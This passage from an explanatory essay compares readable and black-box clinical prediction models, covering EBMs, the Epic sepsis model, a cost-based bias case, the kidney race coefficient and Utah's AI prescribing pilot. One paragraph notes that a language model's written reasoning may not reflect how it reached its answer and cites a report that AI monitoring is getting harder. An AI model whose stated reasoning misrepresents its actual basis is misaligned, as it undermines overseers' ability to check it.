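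Another option is to rewrite a rule inside the trained network. Some editing methods treat a layer of the network as a store in which each internal pattern retrieves a response, and change the response for one pattern. In principle, an editor could make a network respond to a hospital's tag as it responds to blank film. This is the closest equivalent to deleting a term, but the same weights also help to process other patterns, so the edit can affect images without a tag. The only way to check is to test many such images. Orgad and colleagues see great promise in these "surgical" fixes but say the methods aren't yet fully practical. They want researchers to show that an edit has its intended effect without damaging the model's other abilities.

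### Models that predict named concepts first

Developers can also design a network so that part of it is readable. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have named, then bases its answer on those concepts alone. In an invented example for melanoma, the baseline is −3 in log-odds, an irregular pigment network adds 2, and a bluish-white veil over the lesion adds 1.5. If the model detects both in a photo, the total is 0.5, or a 62% chance of melanoma. A dermatologist who sees that the "veil" is only a reflection from the flash can change that concept to "absent", which lowers the total to −1, or a 27% chance.

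This corrects one patient's prediction. If reviewers decide before deployment that the model gives the veil too much weight, they can change the weight. Deleting the weight would lower the log-odds by 1.5 for every lesion the model marks as having a veil and leave predictions for all other lesions unchanged, so the side effects are as predictable as in the pneumonia model.

However, only the second stage of these models, from concepts to diagnosis, is predictable. The first stage is still a neural network, and it might detect a "veil" partly from the tint of the photo. The displayed concept would then look medically sound even though the network partly relied on the lighting. Reviewers would need to check for this with the same tests they use on any other image model, such as shifting the colors and checking whether the concept score changes. Someone also has to label images with the concepts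 before training, and a useful sign that nobody put on the list can't contribute to the diagnosis.

### Looking inside language models

Researchers can also search for concepts in an existing network instead of building them in. Much of this work is on language models, and some of it has been used in practice. Orgad and colleagues mention that Anthropic analyzed the internal activity of its language model Claude during a safety audit in 2025. They also describe methods that change a model's behavior by strengthening or weakening an internal feature while the model runs.

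A medical committee would still find the results hard to use. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, but Orgad and colleagues complain that current methods tend to yield findings such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together". Many of the experiments use small models or cover only how a model picks the next word, whereas a model that summarizes a patient's history writes hundreds of words. Working on a model's internals is also not always the best way to change its behavior. In one benchmark they cite, rewording the instructions or training the model further often worked better.

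Language models can also write out their reasoning in plain English, which a doctor can read without special tools. But the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Developers often use a second AI system to check a model's reasoning and actions, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible appear to be weakening. A reviewer should therefore treat written reasoning like any other post hoc explanation, as a hypothesis to test. If a model writes that it rated a patient as high-risk because of a low oxygen reading, the reviewer can change the reading to normal and run the case again. If the rating stays the same, the oxygen reading probably wasn't the deciding factor, or something else in the record was enough on its own.

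## Accuracy comparisons and the case for testing instead of reading

Auditing a black box takes more work than reading an additive model and resolves fewer questions, so a hospital needs a reason to choose the black box, usually accuracy. On the pneumonia records, the additive model was slightly more accurate than the black boxes, but that comparison used only one set of patients from the 1980s and 46 inputs. In larger comparisons on hospital records, the black box is more accurate, usually by very little.

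### What a readable model gives up

The table compares the best readable model with the best black box on each set of records.

| Prediction | Patients or stays | Readable model | Black box | Black box ahead by (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 296,724 | GA2M, 0.7833 | LogitBoost, 0.7835 | 0.0002 |
| Death or long stay in intensive care, 465 inputs | 35,128 | EBM | Boosted trees | 0.002 to 0.009 |
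| The same, with 11 or 14 inputs | 35,128 | EBM | Boosted trees | 0.001 to 0.010 |
| High risk of falling | about 34,000 | Point score, 0.91 | Boosted trees, 0.94 | 0.03 |

The readmission figures come from the 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues, who trained their models on patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested them on patients from 2013. The intensive-care figures come from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital. The intensive-care models used data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital, stay more than three days, or stay more than seven days. With all 465 inputs, the EBM also beat random forests, another black box, on two of the three tasks. The boosted trees' lead was somewhat larger in precision-recall area, between 0.010 and 0.028.

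Chance could explain some of these gaps. By a standard formula, each readmission figure has a standard error of about 0.003, which is fifteen times the difference between them. The EBM's AUC for death in intensive care was 0.871, with a standard error of about 0.004. A lead of 0.002 could easily be due to chance, but a lead of 0.009 probably isn't, because both models were tested on the same patients. The gap for falls is far too large to be due to chance.

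That gap comes from the Johns Hopkins fall-risk score that Ganjkhanloo and colleagues reweighted. The current score has an AUC of 0.86. The reweighted score kept the cutoffs of 6 and 13 points and has no curves or interactions between pairs of inputs, so it is much less flexible than an EBM. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues report no EBM on these records, so nobody knows how much of the 0.03 is due to making the model readable and how much is due to keeping a form the nurses know.

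It is also unclear what practical benefit the 0.03 difference in AUC would bring. The AUC measures agreement with labels based mostly on staff's preventive measures, not on falls. The new score's results for actual falls are less favorable. Of the 498 stays in which a patient fell, 183 (37%) were high-risk under the current score and 249 (50%) under the reweighted score with extra inputs from the health record. But the new score also put more patients in the high-risk category, 13,171 instead of 7,298. About one in 53 of them fell, compared with one in 40 under the current score. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues give no such counts for the boosted trees, which might identify more patients who fall or might just be better at predicting what nurses do.

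Anyone who reads the new weights will notice that a fall in the six months before admission, which used to add 5 points, now adds none. Other items may already carry that information, or past falls may not have led staff to take extra measures. A reviewer would want to know which explanation is right before approving the score, but could not tell from the AUC that there was anything to ask. In this case a reviewer of the black box could also have raised the question, because the item's SHAP values are close to zero.

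Ganjkhanloo and colleagues argue that the readable score is also more robust. They varied the number of preventive measures that counted as high risk from four to eight. No item's share of the score's total weight moved by more than 2.9 percentage points, whereas one item's share of the SHAP total for the boosted trees ranged from 11% to 35%. But weights and SHAP values are different quantities, and the comparison doesn't show that predictions for patients were steadier.

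### Why Rudin expects little or no trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age and blood pressure. Rudin says simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared.

Data preparation matters to the argument because a readable model can reveal errors in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and in the team's assumptions, and trying again. A benchmark on a fixed dataset leaves out this process, so it may understate how accurate a readable model can become.

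Rudin also cites a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organizers asked entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Black boxes were no more accurate than interpretable models on the data, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

Another example is a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three prior offenses. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses 130 or more inputs. This is a good argument against buying COMPAS, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it may not be the most accurate model possible.

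To explain why accurate readable models might be common, Rudin considers all the models that do nearly as well as the best one, known as the Rashomon set:

all models f with error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε

Here ε is the loss of accuracy that the user will tolerate. A finite dataset can't determine one correct model, and many different models may fit it almost equally well. Two models that each misclassify 100 of 1,000 patients can classify up to 200 of them differently. If the set of models within this tolerance is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably includes some that a simpler function can closely approximate, and that simpler function will then be in the set too.

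This is an argument from probability, and Rudin says only that large sets are likely to be common. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from very different methods often getting similar scores on the same data. The answer also depends on the tolerance, ε. The reweighted fall score counts as good as the boosted trees if ε is 0.03 in AUC, but not if it is 0.01.

Even if a good readable model exists, finding it can be hard. One way to search for short rule lists is to minimize the share of training cases the list gets wrong, plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but an algorithm called CORELS found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. Larger problems are still difficult, and many organizations have nobody trained to work on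 them. Rudin thinks the extra effort is worth it when decisions are important, and proposes that companies selling a black box should at least have to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

If many models get about the same test score but disagree about individual patients, the score can't show which of them is safe to use. A reviewer who can read the models has some basis for choosing.

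### Images, text and time series

Rudin's case is weakest where individual inputs have no meaning on their own. A radiologist learns nothing from a single pixel, so a short list of important pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them.

The proposed solution is a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, for example, it might match the bird's head, throat and feathers to stored examples, weight each match by its importance and add up the results. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. A reviewer can see which examples the network used, but the network learned its own measure of similarity, so two patches of skin might match because of the lighting.

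Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, discusses a neural network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. He distinguishes this moderate kind of interpretability, which combines deep learning with readable parts, from a strong kind that uses only simple models. He doubts the strong kind is feasible in medicine and thinks the moderate kind is more promising.

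The small gaps in the table also leave open how much accuracy a readable model would lose on text or time series. In the intensive-care comparison, the researchers converted each series of measurements into 42 numbers by taking six statistics, such as the mean and the minimum, over seven periods. The EBM and the boosted trees both used these summaries, and the comparison included no network that used the original series. The readmission data likewise contained summaries of doctors' notes. These comparisons show that a readable model loses little accuracy once patient data has been summarized as numbers, but not how much accuracy is lost in the summarizing.

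### Readability falls with size

The additive model for readmission matched the boosted trees almost exactly in accuracy, but it has 4,456 terms, one for each of its 3,956 inputs and 500 for pairs of inputs. Reading them all at the Münster team's pace of three minutes per function would take about 223 hours.

Caruana and colleagues instead show three patients and, for each, the six terms that added most to the risk. One patient had a 93% predicted risk of readmission. Four of the terms count hospital stays: 40 ever, 19 in the last year, 10 in the last six months and 4 in the last three. The other two are for large amounts of an antibiotic and of a drug for high blood pressure and angina. Together the six terms add 1.49 to the log-odds. Going from the average risk of 8.9% to 93% takes about 4.95, so more than two-thirds of the increase comes from terms that aren't shown.

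Caruana and colleagues say that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. That may be manageable for a doctor who wants to understand a single prediction. But reviewing the model one patient at a time has the same weakness as running test cases on a black box, because reviewers can find a faulty rule only if they pick a patient it affects.

Sorting the terms by importance helps, but the choice of measure matters. A dangerous rule about a rare condition has little effect on overall accuracy, so a ranking by lost AUC would put it near the bottom. Caruana and colleagues also suggest ranking terms by the most they can add or subtract for any patient, which would place such a rule higher.

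The other option is a smaller model. In intensive care, cutting the inputs from 465 to 14 lowered the AUC for predicting death by 0.014 to 0.027, for both additive models and black boxes. That drop is larger than the boosted trees' lead over the EBM at either size, so on these records, shortening the model reduced accuracy more than making it readable did. Selecting the 14 inputs automatically generally gave better accuracy than taking the average of each measurement, but it picked inputs such as skewness, which describes how lopsided a set of readings is. The Münster doctors had trouble even with spreads and trends.

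Short models are less exposed to data-entry errors, an advantage that tests on clean records don't measure. Rudin points out that people make typing errors when they fill in the COMPAS survey. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, 73% of surveys with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 13% of surveys with 14 entries.

### Rules written by language models

In 2026, two groups used language models to write short clinical models that run without a language model. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) presents AgentScore, which produces checklists worth one point per item. A language model proposes rules from a description of the data and summary statistics, without seeing any individual patient's records. An ordinary program then tests each rule and discards those that barely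 separate patients with the outcome from the rest, or that pick out nearly the same patients as a rule it has already kept. A second language-model agent rejects rules that make no medical sense, and a third assembles the checklist. The program measures how well the checklist works and sets the cutoff.

One result is a checklist for the risk of death among British patients with cystic fibrosis. Three of its four items concern FEV₁, the amount of air a person can force out in one second, as a percentage of the expected amount. A patient gets a point if it has fallen at least 15% from its best in five years, another if it is 50% or less, and another if it is 30% or less. The fourth point is for at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home. A patient with two points is classed as high risk.

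A reviewer can work out the rule's consequences in a minute. Anyone with an FEV₁ of 30% or less is automatically high-risk, because they also get the point for being under 50%. The antibiotics item counts treatment, so a clinic that prescribes more freely will have more patients rated high-risk even if they are no sicker.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested AgentScore on eight tasks from two hospital databases. The table shows AUCs for two of the tasks, with the standard deviation over five test splits, and the average for all eight.

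| Method | Form | Atrial fibrillation | Acute kidney injury | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Branching questions | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.85 ± 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | Decimal weights | 0.77 ± 0.01 | 0.78 ± 0.00 | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | One point per item | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | Whole-number points | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.76 ± 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Optimal Checklists | One point per item | 0.67 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.00 | 0.62 |

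A checklist that a nurse can add up mentally scores only 0.02 lower than a decision tree on average, though it scores 0.06 lower on kidney injury. The comparison includes no boosted trees or neural networks, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the checklist loses relative to a black box. Much of the checklist's accuracy comes from the program's tests, since checklists that a language model wrote without them averaged 0.59.

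Eighteen clinicians compared AgentScore's checklists with FasterRisk's scores, assuming both were equally accurate, and preferred to deploy AgentScore's in 81% of comparisons. This shows that clinicians like the format, but not that they would find a fault in a checklist. The medical-sense check could even make faults harder to find. It would pass a confounded rule that sounds sensible, and it would probably reject a rule that asthma lowers risk, so nobody would see the strange rule that made the pneumonia team notice a problem with its data.

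The rule programs of Xu and colleagues compared best with other methods when they had very few training patients. With ten training patients from a critical-care database, their program had an F1 score of 0.685, against 0.520 for a CORELS rule list. F1 combines the share of true cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With up to 3,000 training patients, some of the statistical models and neural networks outperformed the rules.

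These scores need careful interpretation because half of the test patients had the condition, so a program that labels every patient positive gets an F1 of 0.667. On another dataset, where the task was to predict depression from blood chemistry, the best average F1 with any language model was 0.664. Those programs were easy to read but nearly useless. They caught 90% of the people with depression but correctly ruled it out for only 19% of those without it, so they were right about 55% of the time.

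The choice of language model also changed the rules. Seven versions had average F1 scores within 0.028 of one another on each dataset, but some produced programs that raised many more false alarms. This is another example of the many-good-models problem, but here a hospital could compare the competing programs line by line. Xu and colleagues warn that the programs may become hard to read when there are many inputs or complicated interactions, and they haven't tried the method on images or free text.

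### The case for relying on tests

Some philosophers think a method should be judged by whether it reliably works, and that the demand to read a model is misplaced. Grote calls this position reliabilism and attributes it to Alex John London and to Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021).

London argues that doctors often use treatments without understanding how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still don't know why lithium stabilizes mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. An experienced doctor's judgment is also partly opaque, and harder to measure than a computer's.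 London concludes that choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and that a blanket preference for simple models is a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the lost accuracy.

Durán and Jongsma reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. They argue that people can't follow complex computations step by step anyway, and that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if there is good evidence that the algorithm is reliable. *Response to our reviewers* acknowledges that their critics' most prominent worry was whether this works. Durán and Jongsma also think that ethical concerns remain even when the results are trustworthy.

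Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this convincing but distinguish between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. The asthma rule illustrates the difference, since a doctor could have excellent grounds for believing that patients with asthma rarely died of pneumonia in these hospitals but no grounds for sending such a patient home.

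Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge of lethal prejudice on practical grounds. Clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one, because a system can save lives only if clinicians use it. The strength of that reason depends on how many clinicians would refuse to use the black box.

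Grote objects to the comparison with drugs. When a randomized trial shows that a drug works, doctors can usually expect a similar effect elsewhere. A model's performance is much less likely to carry over, and the model can fail at a hospital that uses different cameras, labels its data differently or treats a different mix of patients. Deep networks are especially vulnerable because they can rely on so many inputs. Grote doesn't think transparency guarantees good performance in a new hospital, or that it is always necessary. Very large and varied training data might be enough without it, but medical datasets are usually small, and privacy rules make them hard to share.

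Rudin replies that using an interpretable model usually involves no loss of accuracy. If so, London's warning about less accurate models doesn't apply to most risk scores built from tables of records. Rudin adds that people often know things that aren't in the database. COMPAS, for instance, doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. A judge who can't see the formula could easily assume that the score already covers it.

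London and Rudin disagree less than they appear to. London objects to choosing a simpler model over a more accurate one, and Rudin denies that this choice is often necessary. Rudin's reply is much weaker where a black box is clearly more accurate, as it may be for images.

The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than most models meet. London's examples involve randomized trials, in which researchers change what happens to patients and measure the results. Calculating an AUC on old records changes nothing for patients. The pneumonia networks had good AUCs but were still untested by the standard that medicine applies to drugs.

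### A fault that a trial would miss

Even a proper trial can fail to reveal a serious fault in a model. In a hypothetical trial, 2,000 patients receive ordinary care, and 200 of them die. Doctors treating another 2,000 use a black-box model to decide whom to admit, which prevents 50 deaths. But the model has learned to score a rare lung condition as protective, so doctors send home the 20 patients who have it. Their risk of death rises from 5% to 15%, and three of them die instead of one.

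In the trial, 152 patients die in the model group and 200 in the other. That difference is too large to be chance, and the researchers correctly conclude that the model saves lives. But they are very unlikely to notice the two extra deaths among patients with the condition. To detect that harm reliably, they would need about 14,000 patients in each group, so that about 140 had the condition, and they would have to think of checking that condition.

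If the model were additive and included the condition as an input, a reviewer would see a term for it with the wrong sign. The experiments with doctors and data scientists suggest that the reviewer might still let it through, but a hospital could at least remove the term and keep the benefit for everyone else.

### A fault that a reader would miss

Experts who read a rule won't catch an error that fits what they already believe. One of London's examples is a trial that gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. Many people expected such vitamins to protect against disease. The researchers stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements had more cancer and a higher death rate than those who weren't.

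Suppose that developers had fitted a lung-cancer model to medical records before that trial, and that people who took beta-carotene were also healthier in other ways. The model would have given the supplement a negative weight. Reviewers would have understood and approved of that weight, and a clinic that then handed out supplements would have harmed its patients. The model's readability would not have prevented this, because the reviewers themselves wrongly believed that beta-carotene protected against lung cancer, and only a trial could have corrected them.

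A hospital can use both methods, but reading is best done first, so that reviewers can remove a dangerous rule before any patient is exposed to it. Reading first also matters because the trial's result applies only to the version of the model that the doctors used, at the hospitals where they used it. If reviewers edit the model after the trial, or the hospital refits it to new records, the result no longer applies to the model in use.

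## Faults found in systems already in use

Hospitals don't always inspect or test a model before using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt sepsis-prediction tools without first checking them on their own patients. Outsiders may then find a fault years later, after the model has informed many decisions.

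Publicly known cases are a biased sample, because people hear about them only when a model has failed and someone has measured the failure. A hospital that spots a bad rule and drops the model rarely publishes anything, though the Münster review is an exception. If reviewers stopped 50 bad models and missed five, the public record might contain only the five they missed. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often review works, or whether readable models fail less often than black boxes. They are more useful for learning what kinds of fault get through, and whether someone reading the rules could have found them.

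### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic medical records software that serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 Epic released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. The first version is a penalized logistic regression, meaning it was fitted in a way that discourages large weights. This kind of model is relatively easy to read, but the obstacle for outside reviewers was that the formula is proprietary, as with COMPAS.

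A customer discovered the weakness by testing the model on its own patients. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) applied it to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and 6,128 patients without it, according to counts reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

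Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. He explained that the two sides had defined sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

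A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggests a more specific fault. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, the model's score rises at 10:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 10:55. The usual evaluation credits the model with a warning 35 minutes ahead, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. The researchers found that in 85% of sepsis cases at Michigan, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. They then scored the model on three sets of predictions from 77,582 hospital stays.

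| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors showed any sign of suspicion, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Some of the drop could reflect how little data exists so early in a stay. But Kamran and colleagues warn that a model that uses treatments as inputs can get much of its apparent accuracy from what doctors have already noticed. Wong and colleagues list antibiotics among the first version's inputs.

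A reviewer with the list of inputs could have found this fault without any mathematics, by asking what use a sepsis warning is once the patient is on antibiotics. The weight might not have prompted that question, because patients on antibiotics do have sepsis more often and a positive weight therefore looks medically sensible. A reviewer who checked only whether each weight had the right sign would have passed it. The weights also could not have shown how badly the model would do at Michigan, which had to be tested on Michigan's patients.

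Epic released a second version in August 2022, with a newer consensus definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the critical study came out. The new version is a boosted-tree model, which is harder to interpret than the old one, but it performed better when Wong and colleagues compared the two on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. With each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those the old version flagged.

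Boosted trees may not have been the reason, since each health system had also tuned the new version to its own past patients and the definition of sepsis had changed. The new definition includes only patients who eventually got cultures and antibiotics, so if doctors never recognized or treated a patient's sepsis, the study can't count that patient as a case the model missed.

As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version of Epic's sepsis model, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the first, four years after the Michigan study. They may have had reason to, since in a randomized trial in MetroHealth's emergency department in Cleveland, patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see Epic's sepsis warnings. A score that mostly repeats doctors' suspicions might still help if it gets a busy department to act on them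 faster. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study, reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version, so one hospital's result is a poor guide to another's.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Health systems often buy algorithms to identify patients with complex needs, who then get extra help with their care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients have worse access to care. Correcting the disparity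 would have raised Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The rules could look fine because their cost predictions could be accurate. Suppose two patients have equally severe heart failure. One sees her specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year. The other has trouble getting appointments and will cost $7,000. A program that takes patients with predicted costs above $10,000 picks the first and leaves out the second, even if both predictions are exactly right.

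A cardiologist who read this model curve by curve would probably approve it. More diagnoses, drugs and hospital stays would all raise the score, which is reasonable because sicker people generally cost more to treat. The model need not contain a term for race that would raise suspicion, either. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023) uses this case to illustrate how an algorithm can worsen disparities without using race. An ordinary accuracy test would also have missed the fault, because it would have compared predicted costs with actual costs.

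The fault was in the choice of outcome, which developers make before they fit any rules. Anyone who knew that the score predicted cost could have questioned that choice. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* now has reviewers ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that data scientists may not have realized how much unequal access would distort costs, compliance teams may not have known how to audit for that distortion, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect undertreatment. This explanation is a guess made in hindsight, but it fits Agyei's (2026) wider point in *Beyond the algorithm* that nobody has clear responsibility for checking a clinical model at each stage.

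Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing how ill patients with equal scores were, an outcome the algorithm did not predict. An auditor who has the scores and the medical records can do this with any black-box algorithm. Their study covered one algorithm at one academic medical center, so the size of the disparity may differ elsewhere.

A model's rules can sometimes contain clues that the outcome was badly chosen or the records are distorted. The same checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. None has much to do with stroke, but all are more common in the records of people who use a lot of health care. A doctor reading that model would have had good reason to question what it was measuring, but the cost algorithm may not have contained any predictors as odd as these.

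### The race coefficient in the kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. From 2009, many used this equation, known as CKD-EPI:

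eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Scr is the creatinine level in milligrams per deciliter. The constant κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α, which matters only when creatinine is below κ, is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The last factor raises the estimate for a Black patient by 15.9%.

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, the equation gives 141 × (3.5/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^60, or 17.9. If he is Black, it multiplies that by 1.159 and gives 20.8. In the United States, a patient can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once the estimate is 20 or lower. A white man of this age would reach 20 at a creatinine of about 3.2, while a Black man would not reach it until about 3.6.

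This rule was easy to read because it was a single number in a published formula, and a doctor could work out its effect on a patient with a calculator. An older equation, MDRD, also had a race factor. Yet the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology did not set up a task force on the question until July 2020, as *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts. After ten months, the task force recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt a new equation without race.

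The coefficient lasted partly because it described the data correctly. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies* reports that the 2009 equation was based on 8,254 people in ten studies, and earlier research had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* attributes that difference more to culture than to biology. A kidney specialist could therefore fully understand the rule and the evidence for it and still leave it unchanged. The main change by 2021 was in the judgment about whether a patient's race should stand in for whatever causes the difference. The task force weighed consequences for patients as well as accuracy.

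Specialists still disagree about the best repair. The 2021 equation leaves out race and refits all the other numbers:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

Here α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. According to *Cystatin C*, the European federation of clinical laboratories instead kept the 2009 equation and stopped reporting separate values for Black patients, effectively deleting the coefficient. The two approaches give different estimates for the same man.

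| Equation | If he is Black | If he is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race coefficient | 20.8 | 17.9 |
| 2009, coefficient deleted | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 19.2 | 19.2 |

Deleting the race coefficient changes the estimates only for Black patients. Refitting the equation without race spreads the change across all patients, so the 2021 equation tends to underestimate GFR slightly in Black people and overestimate it slightly in everyone else. Researchers disagree about how large the remaining errors are. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* cites one group that found modest bias after removing race and another that found larger bias and poorer accuracy. Both groups favored measuring cystatin C, a protein whose relation to GFR doesn't appear to depend on race. Measuring it requires a different blood test, not just a change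 to the formula.

Lower estimates of kidney function can help patients get a transplant sooner, but they aren't always good for patients, because doctors also use them to reduce the doses of some drugs. Everyone in the dispute could read the formula and calculate who would gain and lose under each proposal. That would have been much harder with a secret score, but being able to read the formula didn't lead anyone to start the dispute sooner.

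### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. Doctors are asked to review its outputs rather than its rules, and they do so less closely as the pilot goes on. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, physicians review prescriptions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and from then on they check a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* instead describes the second stage as covering the next 500 or so patients after the first 100.

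Acne suits this kind of review better than sepsis does, because a dermatologist can check a proposed cream against the photo. The possible damage is also limited. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from topical treatment pathways that the company has approved in advance, and that it doesn't handle severe acne. Experts can therefore review every treatment it might prescribe, even though they can't read how it chooses among them.

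Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand and that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations. Agreement is a loose measure because two good dermatologists may prefer different creams, and a serious mistake counts the same as a difference in preference.

The first 100 patients can reveal only common faults. If one prescription in 100 is harmful, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 patients gets a harmful one. If one in 500 is harmful, the chance is 82%. Even if none of the 100 gets a harmful prescription, the true rate could still be nearly 3%. Reviewing several hundred more patients helps, but they will already have received their prescriptions.

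An earlier Utah pilot, in which another company's AI renews existing prescriptions, led to a dispute about when experts should be involved. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, argued that each refill requires a clinical reassessment, and recommended suspending the program immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. This addressed the concern about individual patients, but the board had also wanted a say in whether and how to use the system. Members of the medical licensing board took part in planning the acne pilot.

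Physicians who check one prescription at a time could also miss a pattern across patients. If Nolla's AI responded to skin tone or lighting, as the skin classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues audited may have done, it might give patients with darker skin slightly weaker treatment than others with equally bad acne. The company already sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes. It could also check for this fault by comparing prescriptions across skin tones for acne of the same severity, or by running the same face through the AI under different lighting.

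## What regulators require to be open to review

Doctors in Utah's acne pilot see the AI's prescriptions but not its rules, and few laws would entitle them to more. A legal demand for "transparency" can mean three quite different things, which the pneumonia model illustrates:

- Disclosure about the model covers how the developers built and tested it. A hospital would learn whose records the model came from, which inputs it uses and how accurate it is.
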